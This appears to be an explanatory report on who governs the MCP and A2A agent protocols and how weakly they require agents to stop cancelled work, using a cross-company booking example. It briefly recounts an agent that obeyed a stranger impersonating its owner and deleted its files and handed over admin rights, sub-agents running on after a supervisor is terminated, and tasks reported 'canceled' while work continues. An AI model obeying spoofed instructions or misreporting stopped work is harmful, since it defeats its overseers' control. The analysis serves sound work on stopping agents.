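# Who governs AI agent protocols, and could they require agents to stop?

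## What are agent protocols, and what does it mean to stop work that crosses companies?

Agent protocols are shared rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with software tools and with one another. An agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool or delegating part of the work to another agent. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly defines agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Without a common protocol, engineers have to write custom code for each pairing of agents that are built on different frameworks and need to hand work to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes this problem in supply chains and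 financial services.

The two main agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which they use to delegate work to other agents. The A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents." The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols.

A single request can therefore start work on several companies' computers. Stopping that work is harder than starting it, because the person who made the request controls only their own company's software and usually cannot see what the other companies' software is doing.

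### MCP: from an agent to its tools

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides MCP into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the AI model, such as a chat assistant, and it enforces permissions and the user's consent. The host runs one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server offers tools, which are functions the model can call, such as searching a database or charging a card. Each server receives only the context it needs for its job. The full conversation stays with the host, and by design no server can "see into" another.

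Jaiswal (2026) recalls in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers first had in mind one AI application talking to a server process on the same machine. A user with that setup can stop the server by closing a program. Many servers are now remote services run by other companies. The July 2026 version suits them better because each request carries all the information a server needs, and any copy of the server can answer it. For long jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a lasting ID that the client can use later to check the job's status. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits.

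### A2A: from one agent to another

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Some uses already involve more than one company. For example, Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants on Huawei and other Android phones, so that a user can start a call or send a message in WeChat by asking the phone's assistant.

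The agent or application that requests work is the A2A client, and the agent that accepts the work is the A2A server, or remote agent. These are roles, so an agent that serves one company's request can then be the client of another agent. This produces a delegation chain, the often branching sequence of agents and tools that carry out one original request.

A client finds a remote agent through its agent card, a structured document with the agent's identity, skills, network address and login requirements. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the card sits at a fixed address on the company's own web domain, where most tools look first. A client can also get the card from a registry, a directory of agents or tool servers, but there is no single global registry. According to Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, organisations can use a public catalogue,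 keep an internal registry or enter the card's location by hand.

The remote agent either replies to the client's request at once or opens a task, which is A2A's unit of work. Each task has an ID that the server generates and a state that changes as the work goes on. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine states. "Submitted" and "working" cover a task in progress. "Input required" and "auth required" mean the agent has paused to wait for information or authorisation. A task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and the ninth value is for an unknown state. An agent can reject a task after starting it if it determines that it can't or won't proceed.

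The remote agent reports all of these states itself. The client reads them by asking repeatedly, by holding a connection open or by registering an address for notifications. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a task does not depend on any such connection, so the work continues if the client disconnects.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The words MUST, SHOULD and MAY indicate how firmly a protocol requires something. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them for internet standards, and A2A's specification adopts those definitions. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that an implementer may depart from for valid reasons, after weighing the full implications. MAY marks something optional.

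The difference matters for stopping. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation SHOULD stop processing the request, but it MAY ignore the message without breaking the rules if the request cannot be cancelled.

Even for a MUST, the definitions set no penalty for an implementer who ignores it; the software just doesn't meet the specification. Bradner also asks standards writers to use words like MUST sparingly, only where systems need them to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. A requirement to stop could plausibly qualify as a way to limit harm.

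### A booking that crosses company lines

Suppose a user asks their company's planning agent to arrange a staff meeting in another city. The planning agent finds a travel vendor's agent card, sends the vendor's agent the request over A2A and gets back a task ID. The vendor's agent calls a payment provider's tool over MCP to pay a deposit. It also delegates the hotel booking to another company's agent over A2A. Then the meeting is cancelled, and the user wants all of this work stopped.

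What the user can do about it depends on who can see and reach each part of the chain.

| Company | What it can see | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's company | Its planning agent; the vendor's agent card; the state, messages and results of the task it gave the vendor | Its planning agent and, by request, that one task |
| The vendor | The planning agent's request; its own agent; the payment call; the task it gave the third company | Its own agent directly; the payment call and the third company's task by request |
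| The payment provider | The payment request and the vendor's credentials | Its own payment tool |
| The third company | The vendor's request; its own agent; any work it has delegated further | Its own agent directly; further work by request |

The gap in the top row is deliberate, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The A2A Protocol's *Core Concepts and Components in A2A* describes it as a "black-box" system whose internal workings, memory and tools the client cannot inspect. Jones and Blount explain that the remote agent may draw on private context or call several internal tools, but the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. This is sensible for ordinary business, since the vendor can change its payment provider or subcontractor without telling every customer's software. But A2A also gives the planning agent no view of the payment call,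 and the user's company may not know the third company is involved.

Suppose the user's company learned the ID of the hotel task and sent a cancellation straight to the third company. The A2A Protocol specification requires a server to check on every request whether the caller has access to the task. If the caller doesn't, the server must answer "not found", as it would for a task that does not exist. Each company sets its own access rules, so the third company could give the user's company access, but it would have to arrange that beforehand. Without that arrangement, the rule that prevents strangers from reading or cancelling customers' bookings also prevents the user from cancelling a booking started on their behalf.

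The records are also scattered, because each layer keeps its own logs. As Ghumare observes in the second part of the same guide, one request can cross from A2A into an agent that calls MCP servers through a further layer. A2A does let one kind of signal travel the length of a chain. An agent that needs authorisation can pause its task and pass the request up to its client, which can pass it up again. But a stop has to travel down the chain, from the user to agents that the user cannot identify.

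### Five things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" to mean at least five measures, which differ in who can take them and whether the agent has to cooperate.

| Measure | What it stops | Who can do it | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | One request or task | The client that started it | Yes |
| Halting an agent | One agent and all its current tasks | The company that runs the agent, or an outsider to whom that company gives an interface for it | No, if the company kills the process; yes, if the agent itself has to act on a message |
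| Revocation | Further use of a credential or permission | Whoever issued the credential | No, but the services that accept it have to check |
| Blocking traffic | Messages that pass one point in the network | Whoever runs that point | No |
| Emergency stop | Many agents or tasks, usually at several companies | No single party under MCP or A2A | Depends on which of the other measures it uses |

Cancellation is the only one of the five that the user's company can apply to the booking itself. The planning agent sends the vendor's agent a message with one task ID, and the vendor's agent will try to comply, though the A2A Protocol specification warns that "success is not guaranteed". This is cooperative cancellation, in which the receiver has at most to acknowledge the message and may decline or fail to carry it out. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of one A2A implementation, cautions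 that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intent to cancel and does not prove that an active worker has stopped, so the user could see the task marked as cancelled while the vendor's agent is still paying the deposit.

Halting an agent is a blunter measure, because when a vendor shuts down its agent, every other customer's booking on that agent stops too. This gives the vendor a reason to keep the power to itself. An outsider would need a halt hook, an interface separate from ordinary task messages through which an authorised party can stop the agent. Only one of A2A's eleven operations ends work, and it cancels a single task. *Airlock* (2026) surveyed the controls built into agent frameworks and found that stopping work already under way mostly relies on cooperation, and that only killing a process forces it to stop.

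Whoever runs the computer hosting an agent has stronger means of stopping it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a hardware design by the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors an agent from outside its host computer. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls for this kind of separation, arguing that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. It also warns that agents can stop too readily. In one case, a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's instructions, shutting itself down, deleting its files and handing over its administrative privileges. Any halt hook therefore needs a reliable check on who is using it.

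Stopping one agent also doesn't stop the agents it has given work to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned. It recommends that the interruption pass down to them. In the booking example, the agent further down the chain belongs to another company, so the vendor cannot simply terminate it. If the vendor terminates its own agent before that agent passes on a cancellation, the third company's agent may keep reserving rooms for a customer that no longer wants them.

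Revoking an agent's credentials leaves it running but takes away its means of acting. A credential is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes revocation as a "legal kill switch" that the parties agree to by contract. It argues that revocation depends little or not at all on the agent's cooperation, because withdrawing one credential invalidates all those derived from it, including those of sub-agents. If the vendor's agent and the third company's agent act on permissions derived from the user's, one withdrawal can disable both. But if the vendor pays the deposit from its own account with its own key, the user has nothing to revoke, and only the vendor or the payment provider can act. In either case, revocation doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

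A gateway is a server placed between agents and whatever they call, and it can log, filter or block messages. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier because each web request now includes its method and tool name in a header. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that a gateway can therefore decide whether to allow a request without reading its contents. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub as a company that uses a gateway's allow-list to control which tools an agent can see.

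But a gateway controls only what passes through it. If the user's company cut its planning agent off from the vendor, the vendor's agent would carry on with the task it had already accepted. Cutting the connection too early would also block the cancellation, which has to travel over it. A gateway at the vendor, though, could hold back the payment call and any new delegation to the third company.

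An emergency stop covers many agents or tasks at once. Someone might want one after finding a dangerous flaw in a widely used agent that has thousands of tasks in progress at companies that have no dealings with each other. A2A has no command for this. As *Airlock* notes, an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them individually, and each server lists only the tasks that the caller has permission to see. The user with the unwanted booking has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The user can ask only the vendor to cancel, but the vendor has to stop its own agent's work and pass the cancellation on, the third company has to act on it, and the payment provider has to refuse or return the deposit.

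## Who decides what MCP and A2A say?

A duty to carry out cancellations would have to be written into MCP and A2A, and a different group controls the text of each. Eight people, four of whom work at Anthropic, decide what goes into MCP. A2A's rules give that decision to a committee where eight companies each hold a seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts both protocols, but its board cannot add rules to either.

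### From two companies to one foundation

According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), the company announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it on 23 June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding organisations. In August 2025 IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A.

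Anthropic kept MCP for longer, until 9 December 2025. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025), written by an Anthropic engineer that July, set out the project's first formal decision rules. In December Anthropic donated MCP to AAIF on the day AAIF launched. Anthropic founded AAIF with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

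A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined AAIF, which also hosts MCP, on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* describes this as a move from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into its foundation for agents. A2A had already belonged to the Linux Foundation for almost fourteen months, so its parent organisation did not change.

AAIF started with fewer than 40 members. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports 247 members on 13 August 2026, and four days later AAIF reported more than 250.

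AAIF is a directed fund, which means the Linux Foundation collects money from member organisations for a stated purpose, and a board made up mostly of those members directs the spending. The protocols are in a different part of the Linux Foundation's legal structure. The Model Context Protocol governance rules describe MCP as a series, roughly a separate legal compartment, of a company called LF Projects, LLC. LF Projects must approve any amendment to MCP's governance, and the rules give AAIF's board no part in amending it.

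### What the foundation can decide

When the Model Context Protocol joined AAIF, its maintainers explained that AAIF's Governing Board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. Each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work.

The board has also appointed a Technical Committee, which defines the requirements for new projects and reviews their applications. The committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, the highest tier of membership, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* by David Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works at AWS. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation still listed the same eight companies on the committee: Anthropic (chair), Microsoft (co-chair), AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI.

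The Technical Committee could, for example, ask the next project that applies to show a working halt hook. But MCP and A2A are already members, so an entry requirement would not apply to them. The foundation's other tools, such as conformance tests and trademarks, affect the companies that implement a protocol but don't change its text.

How much say a member has in the foundation depends largely on what it pays. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists four tiers, with these fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

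| Tier | Fee | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limited to eight members, with no places left | A guaranteed board seat and full voting rights on key decisions |
| Gold | $200,000 | A candidate in the election for one shared board seat; places in working groups and committees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Places in working groups; nominations for committees |
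| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | Community participation; no vote and no board seat |

The board has set up seven working groups, which draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. Three of them work on subjects related to stopping agents, though none has safety or stopping in its name. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the identity and trust group works on portable identity for agents, delegation protocols and how agents pass permissions to one another. In the booking example, that work would affect whether the user could withdraw a permission that the third company's agent relies on. The security and privacy group is writing an industry benchmark for running agents securely. The observability and traceability group covers execution tracing, audits and matching records across systems, which would help someone find the agents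 in a delegation chain before trying to stop them. An IBM employee chairs the identity group with a co-chair from SAP, and employees of Cisco and Datadog lead the observability group.

At least one of these groups is therefore responsible for considering the whole chain, but the groups only advise the foundation and cannot change the protocols themselves. If the identity group wrote a rule on stopping, it would still have to persuade MCP's maintainers and A2A's committee to adopt it.

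### Individuals run MCP, companies run A2A

Under MCP's rules, people earn roles through their work on the project. Each role belongs to the person, not their employer, and the rules reserve no seats for companies. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as the software kits, and Core Maintainers steer the specification. Two Lead Maintainers rank above them, and the rules call this role by its open-source nickname, "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

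In MCP, a Lead Maintainer can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and the Leads appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only the Leads can propose a change to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it. Under the rules, the Leads should explain their reasoning in public.

Soria Parra was the only active Lead until April 2026, when the project promoted Den Delimarsky, who also works at Anthropic (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Of the six other Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton are also Anthropic employees. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) places Clare Liguori at AWS, Caitie McCaffrey at Microsoft and Nick Cooper at OpenAI. The sixth is Kurtis Van Gent. At the roundtable, Soria Parra said that "little has actually changed" in MCP's governance since the donation.

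Under the A2A governance file, in a copy from March 2026, eight companies hold the seats on the protocol's Technical Steering Committee: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that employee at any time. Every member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Google, which created A2A, therefore has one vote in eight, while Anthropic's employees have half the votes on MCP and both vetoes.

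When A2A joined AAIF, the foundation's announcement mentioned no change to the protocol's steering committee, and Axios reported none. The committee is still due to change, because the governance file describes the company seats as a "startup phase" that will give way to a "steady state". The switch is set for eighteen months after the project began, which is December 2026 if counted from June 2025, or for another time the committee chooses. The committee can decide how members will then be selected, and the file suggests elections or seats for the technical leads of subprojects. Either would weaken the link between companies and votes more than the move to AAIF did.

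### Taking a mandatory stop through MCP

Suppose an engineer wants the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to require any server that receives a cancellation to stop the work and report what it has already done. This change would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that goes through a fixed procedure. The MCP guidelines for SEPs use "propose task cancellation" as their example of a title.

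The engineer must first choose between changing the core specification and writing an extension. Under the guidelines, authors should try an idea as an extension first where possible. But an extension goes through the same review and acceptance as a change to the core, and because extensions are optional, a MUST in one binds only the companies that adopt it. The engineer therefore needs to change the core specification, since a vendor that didn't want its agents stopped could leave out an extension.

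The proposal then needs a sponsor, usually one of MCP's own working groups, which are separate from AAIF's. The Tasks and Events group is the natural choice. If the proposal finds no sponsor within 180 days, it goes dormant. Under MCP's working group rules, a significant proposal passes if no member objects within ten days. Any member can block it by filing a written objection that offers alternatives or explains what would resolve the problem. The group then votes, with at least half of its active members taking part, and a simple majority settles routine matters. The dispute goes to the Core Maintainers if the vote doesn't resolve it. A group's lead can also close a proposal that doesn't fit the project's roadmap, but that decision can be appealed.

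In the 16 November version of the MCP roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers worry that MCP's different ways of handling long-running work could end up without a common "cancellation model", and they want these features to fit together. The planned deliverables don't include a mandatory stop, however, and proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The engineer would therefore do well to present the rule as part of the common model.

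The engineer needs a working prototype before the proposal can be accepted. It can be rough, but pseudocode is not enough. The Core Maintainers then review the design and hold a seven-day vote. More than half of all Core Maintainers, including the two Leads, have to vote in favour, and an absence or abstention doesn't count as support. This threshold is very recent and was not yet in the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* of 25 November 2026.

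The engineer needs five of the eight votes. The four voters who work for Anthropic could not pass the rule alone, but no proposal can pass without support from at least one of them. If four people voted against the rule, it would return to draft, because rejection also takes more than half the votes. The engineer could then revise it and try again. A Lead's veto is harder to overcome, because the guidelines preserve the Leads' existing authority.

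An accepted rule is not yet in force. Its author still has to write the specification text, finish a reference implementation (a working example of the rule) and supply a conformance test. The sponsor checks all three before marking the proposal "final". A sponsor who loses interest can hold up the rule, and so can the maintainers of the test suite, who review the conformance test. The official software kits don't have to support the rule at this point.

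The engineer's proposal then has to get into a release. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project moved to two releases a year, in late March and late September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals for it have to be final by a "soft freeze" in mid-January. An engineer starting in December 2026 would almost certainly miss that freeze. For the release of 28 September 2027, reviews start in late March and the soft freeze falls in mid-July. A late objection can't delay the whole release, because an unfinished proposal waits for the next one. But a critic who keeps the discussion going past the July freeze delays the rule by six months.

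The last step may be a deprecation period, in which an old feature stays in the specification while its users move to something else. The Model Context Protocol policy sets a minimum of twelve months from the release that first marks the feature as deprecated. Tightening the rule for the existing cancellation message might avoid this wait, since it removes no message. If the engineer replaced the message with a stronger one, the old message would have to remain available for at least a year. On the planned calendar, it would stay until March 2029, because the September 2028 release falls on the 26th, two days short of twelve months.

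The Core Maintainers can shorten the period to as little as 90 days for an active security risk. They need either a published security advisory or documented attacks, and the problem must be impossible to fix in place. A payment that continued after a cancellation would be a serious failure but would not obviously meet that test. Even after the maintainers remove a feature, software written for an older version of MCP can keep using it.

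The history of Tasks, the feature for long jobs, suggests how quickly the protocol changes in practice. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals dates the original proposal to October 2025. Tasks entered the specification as an experiment the next month, and a second proposal in April 2026 turned it into an extension. In November 2026 the roadmap still described adding it to the core as an eventual aim. Tasks was popular with the maintainers, and companies could ignore it without consequence. A mandatory stop might not have either advantage.

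### The same proposal in A2A

A2A's procedure is shorter and less exact. Under its governance file, people should discuss significant changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with adequate notice and time for comment. The steering committee tries to reach consensus and votes if it has to. At a meeting, at least half of the eight members must be present and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could pass the rule at a meeting of four. An electronic vote needs five of the eight.

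No single company could stop the proposal, but four could defeat it in an electronic vote or at a full meeting without giving reasons. The committee also appoints and removes the maintainers who edit the specification and decides when to issue releases, so a rule it supports would face fewer separate hurdles than it would in MCP.

As in MCP, the engineer could propose an extension instead. According to the A2A documentation, anyone can do this by opening an issue that explains why the core protocol isn't enough. A maintainer has to sponsor the extension as an experiment, and the steering committee can archive or remove it. The extension would again apply only to vendors that chose to adopt it.

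Both protocols would have to adopt the rule for it to cover the whole booking, because the agents communicate over A2A but the payment call goes over MCP. If only A2A adopted it, the vendor's agent would have to stop, but the payment tool could still ignore the cancellation it received. Nobody in either project can make the other adopt the rule, and AAIF's board can't make both adopt it.

### Is the governance neutral?

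AAIF presents itself as neutral. In its announcement about A2A, it argued that the protocol's backers, some of them direct competitors, stay together only because "no single participant controls" the protocol. A2A's voting rules support this claim about control, but it is harder to defend for MCP, where two employees of one company can veto any decision and choose who else gets to vote. AAIF also described its projects in the announcement as "governed in the same way", but MCP and A2A are governed differently.

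Nalley cites MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive displays inside a chat, as evidence that the neutral structure works. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, which Nalley says MCP's move to AAIF made possible. But the index dates the proposal to 21 November 2025, eighteen days before AAIF launched. The two rivals could evidently start on a common standard while Anthropic still owned the protocol, although the foundation may have made it easier to finish.

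A more serious objection is that the companies on the governing bodies sell the products that the protocols govern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell AI models or agent services, and all five have guaranteed places on AAIF's board. Google, Microsoft and AWS also sit on A2A's steering committee. If one of them tried to change a protocol to favor its own products, the others would have a reason to resist. They would not have that reason if they all wanted the same thing. They could all oppose a mandatory stop, for example, because every vendor would have to build it and would be responsible when it failed.

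Companies that mainly use agents might see the matter differently. AAIF's Gold members include JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Wells Fargo, and a bank has good reason to want a vendor's agent to stop when told. Liguori has argued that large organisations value MCP because it lets them "restrict what agents can do". But Gold members share one board seat, which went to a Shopify representative in January 2026. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, joined in August as an Associate and has no vote.

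The board doesn't write the protocols, so a place in one of MCP's working groups is more useful than a board seat. Joining a working group requires time instead of dues. A newcomer has to contribute for three months and get a nomination from an existing member or lead, and the leads and senior maintainers have seven days to object. After that, an engineer from the Center for Democracy & Technology would have the same power to hold up a proposal as an engineer from Google. A proposal for a mandatory stop would still need approval from five of the eight Core Maintainers, and only the two Leads can appoint new ones.

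## What must an agent do today when it is told to cancel?

An agent or tool that receives a cancellation has very few duties. An MCP server should stop work on an ordinary request, but it may have reason to continue. For a long job, the server only has to acknowledge the cancellation. An A2A agent has to reply, but it can refuse to cancel. Neither protocol requires the receiver to pass the cancellation on to any agent or tool it has given work to.

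### Ordinary MCP requests

Cancellation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and how a client cancels depends on how it reaches the server. When both run on the same machine, the client sends a message called `notifications/cancelled` with the ID of the request and sometimes a reason. The server sends no reply to such messages, which MCP's cancellation page calls "fire and forget".

When a client sends a request to a remote server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, the server can keep the connection open to send progress updates and the result. The client cancels the request by closing that connection. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the closure as a cancellation. The server then SHOULD stop work "as soon as practical" and MUST NOT send any further messages about the request.

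A remote server therefore has to recognise the signal and stop sending messages, but ending the work is only a recommendation (a SHOULD). A server MAY also ignore a cancellation message if it doesn't know the request, if it has already finished, or if the request "cannot be cancelled". The rules don't define which requests those are, so the server's developers decide. On a strict reading, these exceptions apply to the one-way cancellation message and not to a closed connection, but the difference hardly matters because developers with a valid reason can depart from a SHOULD anyway.

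After cancelling a request, the client learns almost nothing about the outcome. The server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client SHOULD ignore any response that arrives late. These rules work well for a database search that nobody wants any more. But with a card payment, the missing response would have shown whether the charge went through.

When a connection closes, the server can identify the request it carried but can't determine whether the user pressed "stop", a time limit ran out or the network failed. The MCP specification recommends that clients set a time limit on every request and cancel when it expires, so clients will cancel many requests without anyone deciding to.

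According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, since July 2026 a client can't resume a broken connection and has to send the request again under a new ID. If the server carries on with the first request, it could do the work twice. In the booking example, the vendor would pay two deposits unless the payment tool recognised the duplicate.

The July version did not strengthen the duty to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules from the previous November, receivers also SHOULD stop processing, free resources and send no response, and MAY ignore the cancellation message. The July version did change who can cancel and how. Only clients can now cancel a request they have made, whereas previously either side could. A server still sends the same kind of message when it closes a subscription to updates.

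### Long MCP jobs

Tasks, the MCP feature for long jobs, has had three sets of cancellation rules in less than a year. *SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025) proposed the feature in October 2025. It described Amazon customers whose jobs, such as predicting drug interactions, could run for several hours. The proposal had the client choose the job's ID, but the server now does this.

In that first design, the client cancelled a task with the ordinary one-way message. The receiver SHOULD immediately mark the task "cancelled" and stop all processing. Bansal and Chang accepted that stopping might take time and asked for a best-effort attempt to halt quickly. The message brought no reply, so the client SHOULD keep checking the task's status until it changed. If it didn't change within a reasonable time, the client could assume the cancellation had failed.

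The specification published a month later replaced the one-way message with `tasks/cancel`, a request that gets a reply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), the receiver SHOULD try to stop the work, and it MUST mark the task "cancelled" before replying. The task must keep that label even if the work finishes anyway. A payment tool could therefore charge a card after the cancellation and still be required to report the task as cancelled. Support for `tasks/cancel` was optional.

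Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *SEP-2663*, moved tasks out of the core protocol and into an extension. They gave three main reasons:

- Clients and servers had a confusing way of agreeing whether to use tasks.
- One method forced clients to hold a connection open until the job ended.
- Servers often had no safe way to decide which tasks a client could list.

The Agentic AI Foundation gives much the same account of the redesign. None of the three problems was about stopping work. As an extension, tasks could also change without waiting for a core protocol release.

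Under Chang and McCaffrey's change, a server answers a cancellation request with only an empty acknowledgement. In many systems the server that receives the request is not the one doing the job, and "a separate worker decides whether and when to honor it". If the server replied with the task's status, it would often send the status from before the worker had reacted, and the client could get the same information from its next status check. A client would also be less likely to mistake an empty acknowledgement for proof that the task had changed state.

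This is a good argument for separating the acknowledgement from the outcome, but a server could acknowledge the message at once and still be required to stop the worker later. The new text also drops the duty to stop. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the specification of the current extension, a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". It only has to acknowledge the request, and it decides "whether and when to honor it".

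The extension has no equivalent of the November 2025 rule that a receiver SHOULD attempt to stop. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide advises developers to honour cancellations "when possible", but they are not required to follow that advice. Under MCP, the duty to stop is now weaker for jobs that may run for hours than for requests that may take seconds.

Since the redesign, a task can remain "working" after the acknowledgement and end as "completed" if the work finished first. A client that keeps checking can therefore find out that a payment went through, where under the November 2025 rules it would have seen "cancelled". But the client doesn't have to keep checking, and the extension allows it to delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation.

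The server also affects which cancellation rules apply. If a client declares that it can handle tasks, the server decides for each request whether to create one. If it does, the client has to use `tasks/cancel` to cancel it. A client can keep the stronger SHOULD for ordinary requests by not supporting tasks, but a server that can only do the job as a task will then return an error.

Finally, the extension removed the operation for listing tasks. Chang and McCaffrey did this to protect privacy, since a server that can't reliably tie a task to a caller might show one customer's tasks to another. So a client that loses a task's ID can no longer query the server for what is still running. The extension recommends that clients keep IDs in storage that survives a crash.

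### CancelTask in A2A

A2A has one cancellation operation, CancelTask. The client sends a task ID, optionally with extra information, and the agent replies with the updated task or an error. According to the A2A Protocol specification, the agent "will attempt to cancel the task". The operation's description uses neither MUST nor SHOULD for that attempt.

The attempt to cancel can fail because the task has already ended, or because the agent doesn't support cancellation at the task's current stage. The specification doesn't list the stages at which this can happen. An agent declares on its agent card whether it supports streaming and notifications, but the card has no entry for cancellation, so the client may not find out whether it can cancel a task until it tries.

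CancelTask has two errors of its own. TaskNotCancelableError means that the agent can't cancel the task in its current state, for example because it is already complete. TaskNotFoundError can mean that the ID is wrong, that the client has no access, or that the agent has deleted the task. Sending the same cancellation twice is safe, but the second attempt may return TaskNotFoundError if the agent has already cancelled and deleted the task. A client that lost the first reply then can't tell whether the cancellation succeeded or the ID was wrong.

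To cancel a task, the client also needs its ID while the work is still going on. But by default, A2A's operation for sending a request doesn't return until the task has ended or paused. To get the ID in time, a client can ask for an immediate reply, follow the task through a live stream of updates, or list its tasks to find the right one. For a simple request, the agent may answer directly without creating a task, so there is no task to cancel.

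Closing a connection cancels an ordinary request in MCP, but in A2A the task continues. If the vendor's agent crashed halfway through the booking, the payment tool would have to treat the lost connection as a cancellation, while the third company's agent would keep reserving rooms.

When CancelTask succeeds, the client receives a task marked "canceled". That state is final and is the agent's own account of what happened. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents one A2A interface, says clients should expect no more updates after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancellation. If a tool finished its work a minute later, the client would have no reason to expect a correction.

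### Passing a cancellation on

The cancellation rules in both protocols cover one request or one task, and don't mention work that the receiver has handed to somebody else. A conscientious developer might take "stop processing" to include that work. The vendor's agent can send its own cancellations to the payment tool and the third company, because it is the client of both, but the rules don't require it to.

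None of A2A's states shows that an agent has delegated part of a task. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes adding five states to A2A's list, including "delegated". MCP has conventions for attaching tracing identifiers to requests, which can help operators match records from different systems, but it has no similar convention for cancellations.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes an acknowledgement as evidence that one endpoint accepted or attempted a change of state. Even after the acknowledgement, the underlying work, the tasks delegated from it, and any actions or messages already on their way may still take effect.

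The table sets out the current rules.

| Message | Who may send it | Duty to acknowledge | Duty to stop | Duty to forward | Proof of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, same machine: `notifications/cancelled` | The client that made the request | None | SHOULD; MAY ignore in three cases | None | None |
| MCP over HTTP: closing the connection | The client that made the request; an accidental disconnection also counts | None; further messages are forbidden | SHOULD, as soon as practical | None | None |
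| MCP Tasks extension: `tasks/cancel` | A client with permission to access the task | MUST, with an empty reply | None | None | None required; the server's status report may show "cancelled" |
| A2A: CancelTask | A client with access to the task | Reply with the updated task or an error | The agent "will attempt" it, with no guarantee | None | None required; the agent's report may show "canceled" |

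### Cancelling the booking

Suppose the user cancels the staff meeting while the vendor's agent is still working on the booking. The planning agent sends CancelTask to the vendor with the only task ID it has. What happens to the deposit depends on how far the payment has got.

The payment may be complete before the message arrives. The vendor's task is still open because the hotel booking isn't finished, so the vendor's agent can accept the cancellation and mark the whole task "canceled". But the payment call has ended, so it can't be cancelled over MCP. A refund would need a new request, and neither protocol requires the vendor to make one or to tell the user's company that money has moved. The vendor could attach a receipt to the cancelled task, but if it doesn't, the user may first learn of the deposit from a bank statement.

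If the payment is still in progress as an ordinary request, the vendor's agent can close its connection to the payment server. The server should then stop, but it may already have submitted the charge. The server also can't send the agent any more messages about that request, so the vendor would have to look up the charge another way, such as through a separate call to the payment provider.

If the payment provider runs the payment as an MCP task, it has less of a duty to stop, but the vendor has a better chance of finding out what happened. The vendor's agent sends `tasks/cancel`, gets an empty acknowledgement and keeps checking the task's status. If the task ends as "completed", the vendor knows it has to seek a refund.

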